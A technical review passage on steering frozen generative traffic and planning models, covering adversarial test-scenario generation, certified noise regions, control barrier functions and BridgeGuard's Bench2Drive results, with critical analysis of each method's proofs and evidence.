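Testing an automated vehicle often requires examples of dangerous driving, such as a fast car passing too close to a cyclist. Recordings contain few such moments, and waiting for them on the road is slow and expensive. A frozen traffic model can generate them on request, but it was trained on drivers who mostly avoid each other, so these scenarios are unlike most of its training data.

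### Reversing a collision cost

The simplest way to create danger is to change the sign of a collision cost. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, do this with a diffusion model that drives a background car in a simulator, using the view from its front camera. A separate program picks the car whose route is most likely to conflict with that of the vehicle under test. For ordinary traffic, guidance lowers an avoidance cost whose main term is

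C = Σ softplus((d_safe − dₖ) / κ),

where dₖ is the distance between the two vehicles at time step k, d_safe is a safety distance and κ sets how gradually the cost rises. The function softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is a smooth version of max(0, z). For a dangerous scenario, the program uses −C while the vehicles are within a trigger distance of each other, and switches the cost off otherwise. The gradient that pushed the car away then pulls it closer.

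Reversing a good avoidance cost doesn't necessarily produce a good pursuit cost. An avoidance cost flattens out when the vehicles are far apart, because they no longer need to avoid each other. With d_safe = 6 metres and κ = 1 metre, the reversed cost pulls with a strength of 0.88 at 4 metres, 0.27 at 7 metres and 0.002 at 12 metres, so the pull is weakest when the car has furthest to go. The sum also rewards every time step that the car spends nearby, so following closely for the whole plan can score better than one brief collision.

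Even so, the reversal raised collisions from 5.68 to 20.77 per kilometre when the rule-based planner PDM-Lite drove the vehicle under test. Both rates are far above those in real traffic, partly because the program deliberately gives the background car a conflicting route. The measure also doesn't distinguish collisions that no planner could have avoided from those that expose a planner's mistake. Li and colleagues report realism scores only for the avoidance version and illustrate the pursuit version with example scenes.

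### Searching for a starting noise

*Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues, 2026) presents STRELGen, which searches for starting noise from which the frozen model generates a dangerous scene without any change to the sampling steps.

This requires a deterministic sampler. CTG adds fresh noise at every step, so the same start can lead to many different trajectories. STRELGen's sampler adds none, which makes the finished scene a fixed function of the starting noise z. Call this function G. The program then repeats four steps:

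1. It runs the sampler from z to get a finished scene, G(z).
2. It computes the robustness ρ of a logical formula on that scene.
3. It backpropagates through all the sampling steps to find how ρ changes with z.
4. It moves z a little in the direction that raises ρ.

STRELGen evaluates the formula only on finished scenes, so it avoids the error that comes from scoring an estimate of the clean scene partway through sampling. But every search step requires a complete sampling run of 100 steps and a backward pass through it. Bonin and colleagues report that each search step takes about 0.15 seconds for simple scenarios, compared with about 8 seconds when they evaluated the formula with an older algorithm.

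A stochastic sampler can also work if the program optimises the noise added at every step as well as the starting noise. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, found that this raised the score faster in image generation because it gives finer control over the sample.

### One formula for every pair of road users

In signal temporal logic, a rule about any vehicle and any pedestrian needs a separate copy for each pair, so a scene with 20 vehicles and 10 pedestrians needs 200 copies joined by "or". STRELGen uses spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL), which adds spatial operators. STREL treats the scene as a graph that changes over time. Each road user is a node, and an edge joins two road users who can interact, for example because one can see the other.

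The central operator is "reach". The formula φ R[0,d] ψ holds at a node if a route of length at most d leads from it to a node where ψ holds, and φ holds at every node before the end of the route. The "escape" operator holds at a node if a route through nodes that satisfy φ leads far enough away from it. Other operators follow from these two, including "somewhere", "everywhere" and "surrounded by".

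One of STRELGen's requests is

◊[0,T] ( fast vehicle R[0,d_safe] moving pedestrian or cyclist ),

Standard STREL could check whether a scene satisfied the formula "eventually, a fast vehicle comes within the distance d_safe of a moving pedestrian or cyclist", but gave no usable margin for it. The predicate "is a pedestrian" is either true or false, and small changes to a trajectory don't affect it. It therefore has no gradient, and a score that includes it can't measure how close the scene is to satisfying the formula.

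Bonin and colleagues solve this by giving each node a colour for its type. The colours determine which nodes an operator considers, and the margins come from measured quantities such as speed. For example, the condition "is a pedestrian" becomes "has a speed above zero", applied only to pedestrians. Restricting the routes by colour also reduces the computation.

The example below has one car and one cyclist, with d_safe = 5 metres and "fast" meaning above 10 m/s. (The published predicates also cap speeds at a realistic maximum, which the example leaves out.)

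| Step | Distance (m) | Car's speed (m/s) | Cyclist's speed (m/s) | Robustness of "reach" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13 | 4 | −∞, out of range |
| 2 | 4.5 | 12 | 4 | min(2, 4) = 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 | min(−1, 4) = −1 |

"Eventually" takes the maximum, so the scene scores 2 and satisfies the formula.

The table also shows a gap in the printed definition: distance determines whether a route counts but does not contribute to the margin. If the car never came closer than 9 metres to the cyclist, the score would be −∞. Reducing that distance to 6 metres would not change the score, and neither would changing either road user's speed while the cyclist stayed out of range, so the search would have no gradient to follow. Bonin and colleagues describe the score as reflecting proximity as well as speed, so their software may smooth the distance condition. A developer who implements the printed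 formulas could include d_safe minus the distance as another margin in the minimum.

The formula gives one score per road user. STRELGen takes a smoothed maximum of these scores for a dangerous event, because one near miss is enough to make the scenario dangerous. It takes the minimum for a realism rule that every road user must obey. As with STL, the final check should use the exact maximum.

### The objective and its penalty

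Maximising robustness alone could push z towards noise that the model never met in training. STRELGen therefore maximises

ρ(G(z)) − λ‖z‖²/2,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from a constant, −‖z‖²/2 is the log-density of standard Gaussian noise, so the objective favours noise with a higher density.

The speed example from earlier sections shows the trade-off. The frozen model's speeds have mean 12 m/s and standard deviation 2 m/s, so a deterministic sampler turns a noise value z into the speed 12 + 2z. For a limit of 10 m/s, the robustness is −2 − 2z, and the objective is highest at z = −2/λ. With λ = 1, the search ends at 8 m/s. With λ = 4, it ends at 11 m/s and the car breaks the limit, because the penalty keeps z too close to 0. Exact guidance with strength 1/λ gives the same average speeds but keeps the original spread, whereas a search run to convergence gives every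 car the same speed. Stopping as soon as the formula holds, which Bonin and colleagues allow, preserves more variety.

### High density is not the same as typical noise

The density of a single standard Gaussian noise value is highest at zero, and draws near zero are common. The density of a vector of many such independent values is also highest at zero, but a random draw almost never lands near it, because all the values would have to be near zero at once. The length of a vector with D values is close to √D. For D = 1,000, the length is about 31.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

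Tang and colleagues give the zero vector as an example of noise on which a diffusion model may make large errors, because nothing similar appeared in its training. They also show how a search can go wrong when it leaves the typical region. Starting from an image of a black duck, they optimised the noise to make the picture brighter. After 50 steps the score had improved, but the duck was white and the image no longer matched the request.

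STRELGen's penalty stops z from growing too long, but it also pulls z towards zero. On its own, the penalty multiplies z by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size. If ηλ is 0.01, 100 steps shrink a vector of length 31.6 to 11.6, about 28 standard deviations below the typical length. The robustness gradient may counteract some of this shrinkage, and a short search may barely move z from its random start. Bonin and colleagues do not report the lengths of the optimised vectors, so it is unclear how far they moved.

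STRELGen's base model comes from *Optimizing Diffusion Models for Joint Trajectory Prediction and Controllable Generation* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which saves sampling steps by starting from a Gaussian with a mean and covariance estimated from driving data. The penalty matches this starting distribution only if z is the standard noise before the program rescales and shifts it. If z is the noise after that step, its density is highest at the estimated mean, not at zero.

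A better penalty would grow with the gap between the noise's length and its typical length, √D, as the one in *Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026) does. Length alone is not enough, because a vector with one huge value and 999 zeros can have exactly the right length. Tang and colleagues therefore split the noise into short pieces and penalise it when the mean or covariance of the pieces would be improbable for Gaussian noise. They repeat the check after shuffling the values. In their image tests, this slowed the search slightly and kept the pictures closer to the request.

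*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steers video models that predict what a camera will see after a given action. It combines a length penalty with penalties on correlations between noise values and on an uneven frequency spectrum. In a toy test, a simulated car has a 20% chance at each step of turning the wrong way, so the researchers can calculate which of 5,000 action sequences could lead to a crash. With the penalties, the search found most of the possible crashes and rarely produced impossible ones. Without them, it often produced crashes that could not happen, as did gradient guidance during sampling. Picking the worst of ten random samples missed many real dangers. This is direct evidence that typical noise matters for plausibility, although it comes from one simple task.

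Seo and colleagues also tried to steer a driving video model into collisions. They succeeded with a version they had fine-tuned on crash videos. Steered samples from the original version, which had not learned from collisions, matched the request less well than random samples from the fine-tuned version. Therefore, if the training data lacks an event, a plausibility penalty can prevent a tester from generating it.

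The same conflict affects STRELGen. Ordinary recordings contain very few collisions, so a generated collision is likely to fall outside the recorded behaviour, even if its starting noise is typical. The claim that STRELGen's scenes stay close to the data is more plausible for near misses.

### The Argoverse 2 test

Bonin and colleagues tested STRELGen on Argoverse 2, a dataset of more than 250,000 driving scenes from six regions of the United States. The model takes five seconds of traffic as input and generates the next six. They listed the ten validation scenes with the most road users and the ten with the most varied types of road user, then sampled three scenes from the combined list. They assigned one request to each scene and generated 30 futures with STRELGen and 30 without guidance.

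Guidance raised the share of scenes that satisfied the researchers' formula from about 13.6% to 100%. They also counted potential collisions, in which a vehicle came within 0.9 metres of another road user.

| Request | Potential collisions without guidance | Potential collisions with STRELGen |
|---|---|---|
| Fast vehicle close to a moving pedestrian or cyclist | 0 of 30 (0%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Fast vehicle with a slow vehicle ahead | 5 of 30 (17%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
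| Fast car surrounded by slow cars | 0 of 30 (0%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

The 100% figure is weak evidence that the gradient search helps. When a search fails, STRELGen draws new starting noise and tries again until the formula holds, so every scene it returns satisfies the formula. Redrawing alone, without any gradient, could achieve the same result. If a formula held in 13.6% of unguided scenes, this would take about seven attempts on average, and 32 attempts would be enough 99% of the time. The 13.6% is an overall figure, so redrawing might take much longer for some requests. The number of restarts would show how much the search helps, but the paper does not report it. Certified guidance, covered in the next section, instead looks for whole regions of starting noise that satisfy a formula.

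The collision counts are more informative, because the formulas do not require contact. The increase is clear for the fast vehicle behind a slow one. For pedestrians and cyclists, a difference of five cases to none would arise by chance about one time in twenty if guidance had no effect. Each request also used a different scene, so the differences between requests may come from the roads and traffic. The definition of a potential collision is also unclear. The researchers measured the minimum distance in each scene between the centres of road users. If they also used centres to count potential collisions, the count misses many contacts, because two cars side by side touch when their centres are about 2 metres apart.

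The only baseline was unguided sampling. A fairer one would keep only the unguided scenes that satisfy the formula, then count the potential collisions among them. This would show whether the search finds more dangerous scenes than repeated sampling does. It would also be useful to compare STRELGen with guidance during sampling, especially since Wang and colleagues had already published a fast guided sampler for the same base model and dataset.

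Bonin and colleagues judged plausibility mainly by looking at the generated trajectories, which they describe as coherent and aligned with the road. They had also written formulas against sudden changes of heading and overlapping vehicles, but considered the noise penalty sufficient. They could have used those formulas to score both sets of scenes after generation, which would have measured realism with little extra work. The rule against overlap would also help a tester who wants near misses, which give a planner a chance to respond.

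STRELGen generates all the road users together, and no automated vehicle took part in the test. If a planner controlled one of the cars, it might brake early and prevent the dangerous moment. The researchers propose optimising the noise against a particular planner as future work.

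## Certified guidance and BridgeGuard: methods that aim to guarantee the constraint

A developer can check a finished trajectory against a formula and discard it if it fails. A guarantee rules out failures in advance, but it is a theorem and holds only under its assumptions. The four methods below range from a strict proof about one vehicle in a static maze to a road-driving system whose proof does not cover the program that drives the car.

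### Certifying regions of starting noise

STRELGen searches for a single starting noise z whose trajectory satisfies a formula. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025) look for regions where every z gives a trajectory that satisfies it, and draw noise only from those regions. The generative model stays frozen.

The program finds the regions as follows:

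1. It draws a random z and uses the gradient of the STL robustness to move it to a point whose trajectory satisfies the formula.
2. It places a box around that point, extending 0.01 to either side in every noise value.
3. A verifier, which is software that bounds a network's output over a whole set of inputs, checks whether every point in the box satisfies the formula.
4. If the box passes, the program widens it by 0.005 on each side and checks again.
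5. When a box fails or touches another one, the program keeps the last box that passed and starts again from a new random z.

The printed algorithm differs at step 5, where it tests the enlarged box that has just failed, so it would never keep any box. An implementation has to go back to the previous box size.

### Bound propagation on a tiny network

A box contains infinitely many points, so the verifier can't test them one by one. It calculates bounds layer by layer instead. Take a network with a single noise value z that outputs a car's distance from the road edge in metres:

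distance = ReLU(z + 2) − ReLU(z).

ReLU(v), a standard function in neural networks, is the larger of v and 0. The rule requires a distance above 0.5 metres, and the box contains every z from −1 to 1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each part separately. ReLU(z + 2) lies between 1 and 3, and ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 1. This gives a lower bound of 1 − 1 = 0 on the distance, which is too low to certify the box. The bound is pessimistic because it combines ReLU(z + 2) at z = −1 with ReLU(z) at z = 1.

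Linear bounds avoid this by keeping z in the formula. Inside the box, z + 2 is always positive, so ReLU(z + 2) is simply z + 2. ReLU(z) has a bend at zero, but it never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

distance ≥ (z + 2) − (z + 1)/2 = z/2 + 1.5,

which is at least 1 metre everywhere in the box. The box passes.

For a box from −c to c, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 2 − 2c and the linear method gives 2 − c. Interval arithmetic can therefore certify boxes up to c = 0.75, while the linear method can certify them up to c = 1.5. Every z above −1.5 satisfies the rule, which covers 93% of random draws. The largest certified box covers 87%, because a box centred on zero excludes the draws above 1.5, which also satisfy the rule.

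Giacomarra and colleagues found interval arithmetic too loose to be useful on their models, so they used linear bounds. They add the STL formula to the network as extra layers that output 1 if the trajectory satisfies it and 0 if not. A box passes if the lower bound on this output is 1. The verifier may therefore reject a box whose trajectories all satisfy the formula, but it never accepts a box that contains a violation.

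To sample, the program picks a box with probability proportional to the share of random noise that falls inside it. If two boxes contain 2% and 6% of random draws, it picks them 25% and 75% of the time. It then draws each noise value from a normal distribution cut off at the sides of the box. This keeps the relative likelihood of any two noise samples in the boxes the same as under the original distribution.

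A box can contain a very small share of random draws. With 30 noise values, a box that extends 0.5 to either side of zero contains about 3 in every 10 trillion. Giacomarra and colleagues acknowledge that their boxes cover only a small part of the noise distribution, so the certified model may lose much of the original model's variety.

### Four tasks without traffic

The researchers tested a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns noise into a trajectory in a single pass, and a diffusion model, which used six denoising steps with no fresh noise added along the way. The percentages below are for the GAN.

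| Task | Time steps, GAN / diffusion | Compliant without steering | Compliant after gradient search | Compliant with certified guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a U-shaped maze without touching the walls | 24 / 17 | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Turn left at a junction and stay on the road | 23 / 16 | 27% | 72% | 100% |
| Reach a goal past fixed obstacles | 15 / 15 | 11% | 96% | 100% |
| Fly a drone between buildings | 30 / not run | 47% | 99% | 100% |

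The gradient search optimises the starting noise, as STRELGen does, so the comparison doesn't test guidance during sampling. The search also moved the noise far from typical values. In the drone task, the reported likelihoods imply that the squared length of the noise vector averaged about 86 after the search and about 39 with certified guidance, compared with a normal value of about 30.

The paper gives no parameter counts, but the size of the outputs shows how small the problems are. The diffusion model generates at most 17 positions in a plane, or 34 numbers. Diffusion Planner generates 3,520 numbers for each plan. Even at the smaller size, verification was slow:

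| Operation | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Check one box once | about 2 minutes | about 2 hours |
| Draw 200 compliant trajectories from certified boxes | 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Find 200 compliant trajectories by gradient search | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Draw from the unsteered model until 200 comply | 3 seconds | 15 seconds |

Widening one box from 0.01 to 0.1 requires 19 checks, which would take about 38 hours for the diffusion model. Verification time grew so quickly with model size that the researchers could not run the drone task with diffusion.

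The last row of the table gives the strongest argument against certification for tasks like these. Drawing ordinary samples and checking each against the exact formula took 15 milliseconds per compliant trajectory with the GAN. A trajectory that passes the check satisfies the formula just as surely as a certified one, and redrawing keeps the full variety of compliant behaviour. Certification makes more sense when compliant samples are too rare to find by redrawing, or when a planner needs one within a fixed time, because redrawing can fail many times in a row.

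The guarantee of probability 1 also applies to only one starting condition at a time. A vehicle that replans ten times a second starts each plan from a new position and would need new boxes every time. Giacomarra and colleagues name this as the main problem for future work. The formula covers positions only at the time steps, so a path could clip a corner between two of them. The guarantee also assumes that the vehicle follows the plan exactly. Even the junction task has no other road users, and verification on a real road would also require bounds on what other drivers might do.

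### Control barrier functions

Certifying a box is slow because the proof has to cover every point in it. A control barrier function makes a cheaper kind of proof possible, which follows one state and ensures that each step keeps it safe. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones, and requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − a) · h(current state), with a between 0 and 1.

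If h is nonnegative now, the right-hand side is too, so the next state is also safe. The same argument applies at every later step.

Suppose a car must stay at least 5 metres behind a stopped truck. If the gap is 25 metres, h = 25 − 5 = 20. With a = 0.1, h must be at least 18 after the next time step, so the car may close the gap by at most 2 metres. If a time step lasts 0.1 seconds, the car can drive at up to 20 m/s. A plan to drive at 23 m/s would reduce h to 17.7, so a safety filter would lower the speed to 20 m/s. At the next step, the limit would be 18 m/s.

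However, the car cannot obey that limit. Slowing from 20 to 18 m/s in a tenth of a second requires braking at 20 m/s², and an ordinary car can brake at only about 8 m/s² on a dry road. The proof works only if the vehicle always has some action that satisfies the inequality. A usable barrier for a car would therefore subtract the braking distance from the gap.

Two methods from 2026 define the "next state" in a generative planner differently, one as the same trajectory after one more denoising step and the other as the vehicle's position one moment later in the plan.

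### A barrier that tightens during sampling

In *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) apply the inequality from one sampling step to the next. Starting noise almost never satisfies a constraint, so they add a relaxation ε to the barrier h and apply the inequality to h + ε. The relaxation starts at least as large as the initial violation and shrinks to zero by the end of sampling.

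For example, if the speed limit is 10 m/s, then h = 10 − v. The noisy starting speed is 14 m/s, and the relaxation ε starts at 4 and falls evenly to zero over ten steps. Halfway through, ε is 2. If the speed is then 11.5 m/s, h + ε = 0.5. With a = 0.05, h + ε must be at least 0.475 at the next step, where ε is 1.6, so the speed may be at most 11.125 m/s. If the frozen model's step leads to 11.3 m/s, the program subtracts 0.175 m/s. If the model's step already satisfies the inequality, the program changes nothing. At the last step ε is zero, so the final speed cannot exceed 10 m/s.

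The proof also covers samplers that add random noise at every step, because the program draws the noise before calculating the correction. The proof holds for a safe set of any shape.

However, the theorem requires the exact inequality, and the program enforces a linear approximation of it. The two are identical for a speed limit but differ for a curved constraint, such as distance from another car. Gadginmath and colleagues do not bound the total error. They observed no violations in their finished samples, and a developer could check each new sample by computing h once more.

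They recommend tightening the barrier early in sampling to keep the approximation error small. Their evidence is an image test in which an exponential schedule had the lowest maximum error, 5.81, and a cubic schedule, which they describe as tightening late, had the highest, 22.69. But by its printed formula, the cubic schedule tightens early, with 12.5% of the relaxation left halfway through sampling, compared with 18% for the exponential one. The test therefore doesn't support the recommendation.

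In the test closest to driving, a simulated robot arm pushes a block, with a limit on how abruptly the planned motion may change. The unfiltered policy broke this limit 14 times per episode on average. With the filter, the policy never broke it in 100 episodes, and the task reward stayed at 0.92. Computing time rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds per sample.

Smoothness depends only on the planned motion, whereas avoiding a collision also depends on where everything else will be. Gadginmath and colleagues leave collision avoidance to future work because it needs a model that converts actions into positions. A unicycle model could do this for the controlled car, but the positions of other cars would still be predictions. A car between two others also has two constraints on the same motion, and there may be no correction that satisfies both.

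The researchers also tried using image classifiers as barriers. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe images as safe, and the filter did nothing in those cases. The theorem can then hold exactly even though the output is unsafe.

### D-SafeMPC: guidance followed by projection

Su and colleagues compared guidance with projection for GuidedWAM but did not combine them. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) combines the two for a robot arm. Its sampler takes 20 denoising steps. After the first few, guidance pushes the plan away from obstacles and towards the goal, using the gradients of the barrier inequality and of a similar condition on the distance to the goal. In the last ten steps, an optimiser also moves the guided plan to a nearby one that obeys the constraints and the robot's equations of motion, and this corrected plan goes into the next denoising step.

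Sayar and colleagues cite the standard theorem that a robot stays safe if every action satisfies the barrier inequality. But the optimiser, as printed, only requires h ≥ 0 at each planned time step. The guidance includes the inequality as a soft constraint. The hard constraint therefore covers one plan at a time, and only if the optimiser finds a solution, which the paper does not prove it will. The method also assumes that the planner has every obstacle's future positions for the whole plan.

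| | Constricting barrier | D-SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|
| What the theorem says | The finished sample is safe if the exact inequality holds at every sampling step | The robot stays safe if every action satisfies the inequality |
| What the program enforces | A linear approximation of the inequality | h ≥ 0 at each planned time step, if the optimiser succeeds |
| Model of the world | None, since the tested constraints concern only the sample | Known equations of motion and known future positions of obstacles |
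| Extra computation | 16 milliseconds per sample in the robot test | One optimisation at each of the last ten denoising steps |

The next table shows how often the arm reached its goal without breaking any constraint. In three of the four settings, some obstacles moved in circles and did not react to the robot.

| Method | Static obstacles | Moving, setting 1 | Moving, setting 2 | Moving, setting 3 |
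|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance only (CoBL) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.775 | 0.80 |
| Projection only (DPCC-C) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| Guidance and projection (D-SafeMPC) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.925 |

Combining the methods worked best with moving obstacles. Another version of the projection method, with a safety margin, came closer there (0.80, 0.60 and 0.75) but still scored lower. Each planner had only 20 evaluations, so the small disadvantage with static obstacles may be due to chance. D-SafeMPC also planned faster than the other methods that use projection. Sayar and colleagues attribute this to guidance, which gives the optimiser a better starting plan.

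D-SafeMPC obeyed every constraint in the trials where it reached the goal, but it failed to reach the goal in up to a fifth of trials. A robot arm can often stop when it has no safe plan, but a car on a motorway needs a fallback that is safe among moving traffic.

### BridgeGuard: a correction that strengthens as noise vanishes

*BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) brings a method with a safety proof to closed-loop road driving. It applies the method to two frozen planners. BridgeDrive picks one of a set of stored paths and refines it step by step, while DiffusionDrive-geo starts from noisy versions of several stored paths. Both planners output a path and, separately, a target speed.

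With ordinary guidance, no finite strength γ removes every violation. BridgeGuard builds on an earlier method, manually bridged models, in which the strength grows without limit as the noise level t approaches zero. The cost is zero for every safe trajectory and positive for every unsafe one, so the growing strength makes unsafe trajectories less and less likely without favouring one safe trajectory over another.

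The guidance strength γ needs to grow during sampling because corrections fade if it stays constant. For the straight-line path of flow matching, guidance shifts the clean estimate by the cost gradient multiplied by γt²/(1 − t). Between t = 0.5 and t = 0.1, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.011 if γ = 1, but only from 1 to 0.11 if γ = 1/t, which makes the correction at t = 0.1 ten times as large. BridgeDrive uses a different noise schedule, but the strength has the same role.

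Corrections made late in sampling, when little noise remains, can move samples further from the model's own distribution. Gadginmath and colleagues bound this shift for their filter, and a correction of a given size counts 100 times as much in the bound when the noise is a tenth as large. GuidedWAM leaves the last steps unguided for a similar reason. BridgeGuard instead keeps the path smooth by restricting what a correction can change.

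### The learned distance field

BridgeGuard represents each obstacle as a rounded rectangle with half-length a and half-width b. For a point at (x, y) relative to the obstacle's centre,

Γ = (x/a)⁸ + (y/b)⁸ − 1, and cost = max(0, arctan(−Γ)).

The cost is zero outside the obstacle and rises to 0.79 at its centre, with nearly all of the rise close to the edge. Along the obstacle's length, the push halfway between the centre and the bumper is about 255 times weaker than just inside the bumper. A path that runs deep into another car therefore gets almost no correction, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

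On the road, the planner doesn't receive the exact positions of obstacles. Qiu and colleagues therefore train a network, DistanceFieldNet, to predict the cost and its gradient from the planner's sensor features, for any position up to half a second ahead. Training the network took about 190 GPU hours. The planner stays frozen, but a different kind of rule would need a new learned field.

The success rate depends on the points used to train the network. Recorded expert paths rarely enter dangerous areas, so the network learns little about those areas from them. Training on ten points per scene from expert paths gave an average success rate of 70.2%, below the 75.0% of BridgeDrive without any correction. Training on 20 points taken from the stored paths gave 75.2%.

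As printed, the safe set also leaves out the size of the controlled car. It requires each point of the planned path to lie outside the other car's outline, with no added margin. For two cars side by side, each 2 metres wide, a plan counts as safe until their centres are 1 metre apart, but the cars touch at 2 metres, so even guaranteeing that the plan stays in this set would not rule out collisions.

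### Three curve parameters and a fixed speed

Moving individual points could bend the path sharply. At each sampling step, BridgeGuard fits a curve to the predicted path,

y = η₁x + η₂x² + η₄x⁴,

where x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the side. It changes the three coefficients to lower the cost and passes the new curve back to the planner.

A local push then moves the whole path, but it moves the far end most because the fourth-power term dominates. With x in metres and the published equal weighting of the coefficients, a push that shifts the path by 10 centimetres at 5 metres ahead shifts it by less than a centimetre at 2.5 metres and by 1.6 metres at 10 metres. The planner can reshape the path at the next sampling step, and the car replans before it reaches the far end.

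BridgeGuard's correction doesn't change the target speed, so it can steer around an obstacle but cannot brake for it. This leaves no good option when a stopped truck blocks the only lane. In one published example, the car gives way during a lane change, but any slowing there must come from the frozen planner, which chooses a new speed as the situation changes.

### What the proof assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that the finished trajectory lies in the safe set with probability 1 for an idealised process that runs in continuous time, corrects every position directly and uses the exact cost. The implementation takes a limited number of steps, caps the guidance strength and corrects a fitted curve with a learned field. They state that the proof doesn't extend to this implementation.

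The idealised result requires the average cost not to exceed the average squared gradient. For a car 4.5 metres long, the cost halfway between the centre and the bumper is 0.78 and the squared gradient is 0.0002, so the condition can hold only if the sampler rarely produces paths that run that far into an obstacle. The result also requires the curvature of the cost to be limited, but the published cost has a sharp kink at the obstacle's edge, so strictly the theorem does not cover it.

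The printed proof also needs an assumption about the noise intensity g². The process multiplies the correction by g², but the proof uses only the growth of γ. If γ is 1/t and g² is 2t, their product is always 2, and a correction of constant strength may reduce a violation without eliminating it. Requiring g² to stay above some positive value would fix the proof.

### Results on Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. The success rate is the share of routes completed without any infractions.

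| Frozen planner | Driving score, without → with BridgeGuard | Success rate, without → with BridgeGuard |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive-geo | 80.79 → 90.46 | 58.18% → 74.09% |
| BridgeDrive | 87.99 → 90.88 | 74.99% → 76.36% |
| BridgeDrive, trained on the LEAD dataset | 96.34 → 96.76 | 89.25% → 89.78% |

DiffusionDrive-geo gained the most, with 35 more successful routes. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because it started with more collisions to correct.

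Adding BridgeGuard to BridgeDrive gains three successful routes. Over repeated runs, the success rate averaged 75.23%, with a spread of about one point, so there is little sign of a real improvement. The gain in driving score is more convincing, since the repeated runs averaged 90.96, but it depends on the curve's fourth-power term. Without that term, the driving score was 88.65 and the success rate fell to 73.18%, below that of BridgeDrive alone.

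Better training data improved BridgeDrive's success rate far more than BridgeGuard did. Training on LEAD, a dataset designed to narrow the gap between what the expert driver and the learning planner can observe, raised the rate by 14 points. Adding BridgeGuard then raised it by another half a point, which is within the spread between runs, and the comfort score fell from 23.2 to 20.4.

Almost a quarter of the original routes still failed with BridgeGuard. The paper doesn't report how many of those failures were collisions that steering could have prevented and how many called for braking. It also includes no run with a constant guidance strength, so we don't know whether the growing strength that the proof depends on contributed to the gains.

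## Why guided trajectories still break the rule

Every system described so far either left some violations or avoided them with some drawback. All of them need a trained planner or traffic model, so the table's third column lists only training beyond that.

| System | Where the gradient acts | Further training | Guarantee | Failure or limit observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | Noisy controls, at every noise level | None | None | 34% of vehicles still off the road under the off-road rule |
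| CTG++ | As in CTG, for the whole scene | None | None | Some generated code encoded the wrong request |
| Diffusion-ES | No gradient; search over finished plans | None | None | Did not beat a hand-designed planner on four of eight manoeuvres |
| TOAD | No gradient; search with a learned scorer | None if a scorer exists | None | Worse than the original plan in 21–35% of scenes |
| Diffusion Planner | Clean estimate, through the network | None | None | Collision cost alone pushed the car off the road in one scene |
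| G2DP | Noisy plan, in the last two steps | Occupancy network | None | Two-thirds of the shortfall in collision avoidance remained |
| GuidedWAM | Clean estimate, bypassing the network | None | None | Car off the road in 18–23% of synthetic scenes, even with the true road edge |
| STRELGen | Starting noise | None | Returned scenes satisfy the formula, because the program retries | Printed score has no gradient until road users are in range |
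| Certified guidance | Starting noise | None | Formula holds at every time step, for one starting condition | Verification too slow for the larger diffusion task |
| Constricting barrier | Every sampling step | None for a formula | Finished sample is safe if the exact inequality holds throughout | Classifiers used as barriers passed unsafe images |
| D-SafeMPC | Noisy plan, with an optimiser in the last ten steps | None | Planned time steps are safe if the optimiser succeeds | Robot missed its goal in up to a fifth of trials |
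| BridgeGuard | Coefficients of a curve fitted to the path | Distance field | Proof for an idealised process only | Almost a quarter of routes failed with the original BridgeDrive |

Even the strongest guarantees these programs enforce cover one finished plan, not the path a car drives after replanning many times. Earlier sections traced violations to errors in the clean estimate, smoothed or contradictory formulas, and wrong predictions of other drivers, but guidance can still fail when none of these is present.

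### The cost falls but the driving is wrong

Guidance can reach a low cost without producing the behaviour the developer wanted. Shen and colleagues observed this in image generation in 2024 and attributed it to how steeply a classifier's loss can change. If slightly changing a few pixels sharply lowers the loss, following the gradient can reduce the loss without visibly changing the image.

Averaging the loss over random noise limits how steep it can be. If the loss stays between −C and C and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged loss can't change faster than about 0.8·C/σ. Suppose a learned collision score drops from 1 to 0 when a path moves sideways by a millimetre. If the score is averaged over random shifts with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the same move changes it by at most 0.004. Classifiers trained on noisy images get some of this smoothing, but a network trained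 only on clean data does not.

Shen and colleagues illustrated the difference by generating images from each classifier's gradient alone, without a diffusion model. After 1,000 steps, the image from the classifier trained on noisy images resembled the requested bird, while the one from the classifier trained on clean images was unrecognisable. Their remedy is to average the gradient over about ten randomly shifted, resized or recoloured copies of the image. A driving system with a learned cost could similarly average the cost's gradient over slightly shifted copies of a trajectory.

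They left this remedy out of their experiments on human motion, where the cost was a formula and the problem was less evident. Formulas have a different weakness when a method skips the backward pass through the network, as GuidedWAM does. Shen and colleagues tried this shortcut with a cost that depended only on where a person ended up. The guidance acted only on the last position, and the method did not steer accurately to the target. If a driving plan has a position every 0.1 seconds and ends 2 metres to the side of its target, moving only the last position would bring such a cost to zero, but the car would have to move sideways at 20 m/s. Models that generate accelerations, such as CTG, avoid this problem.

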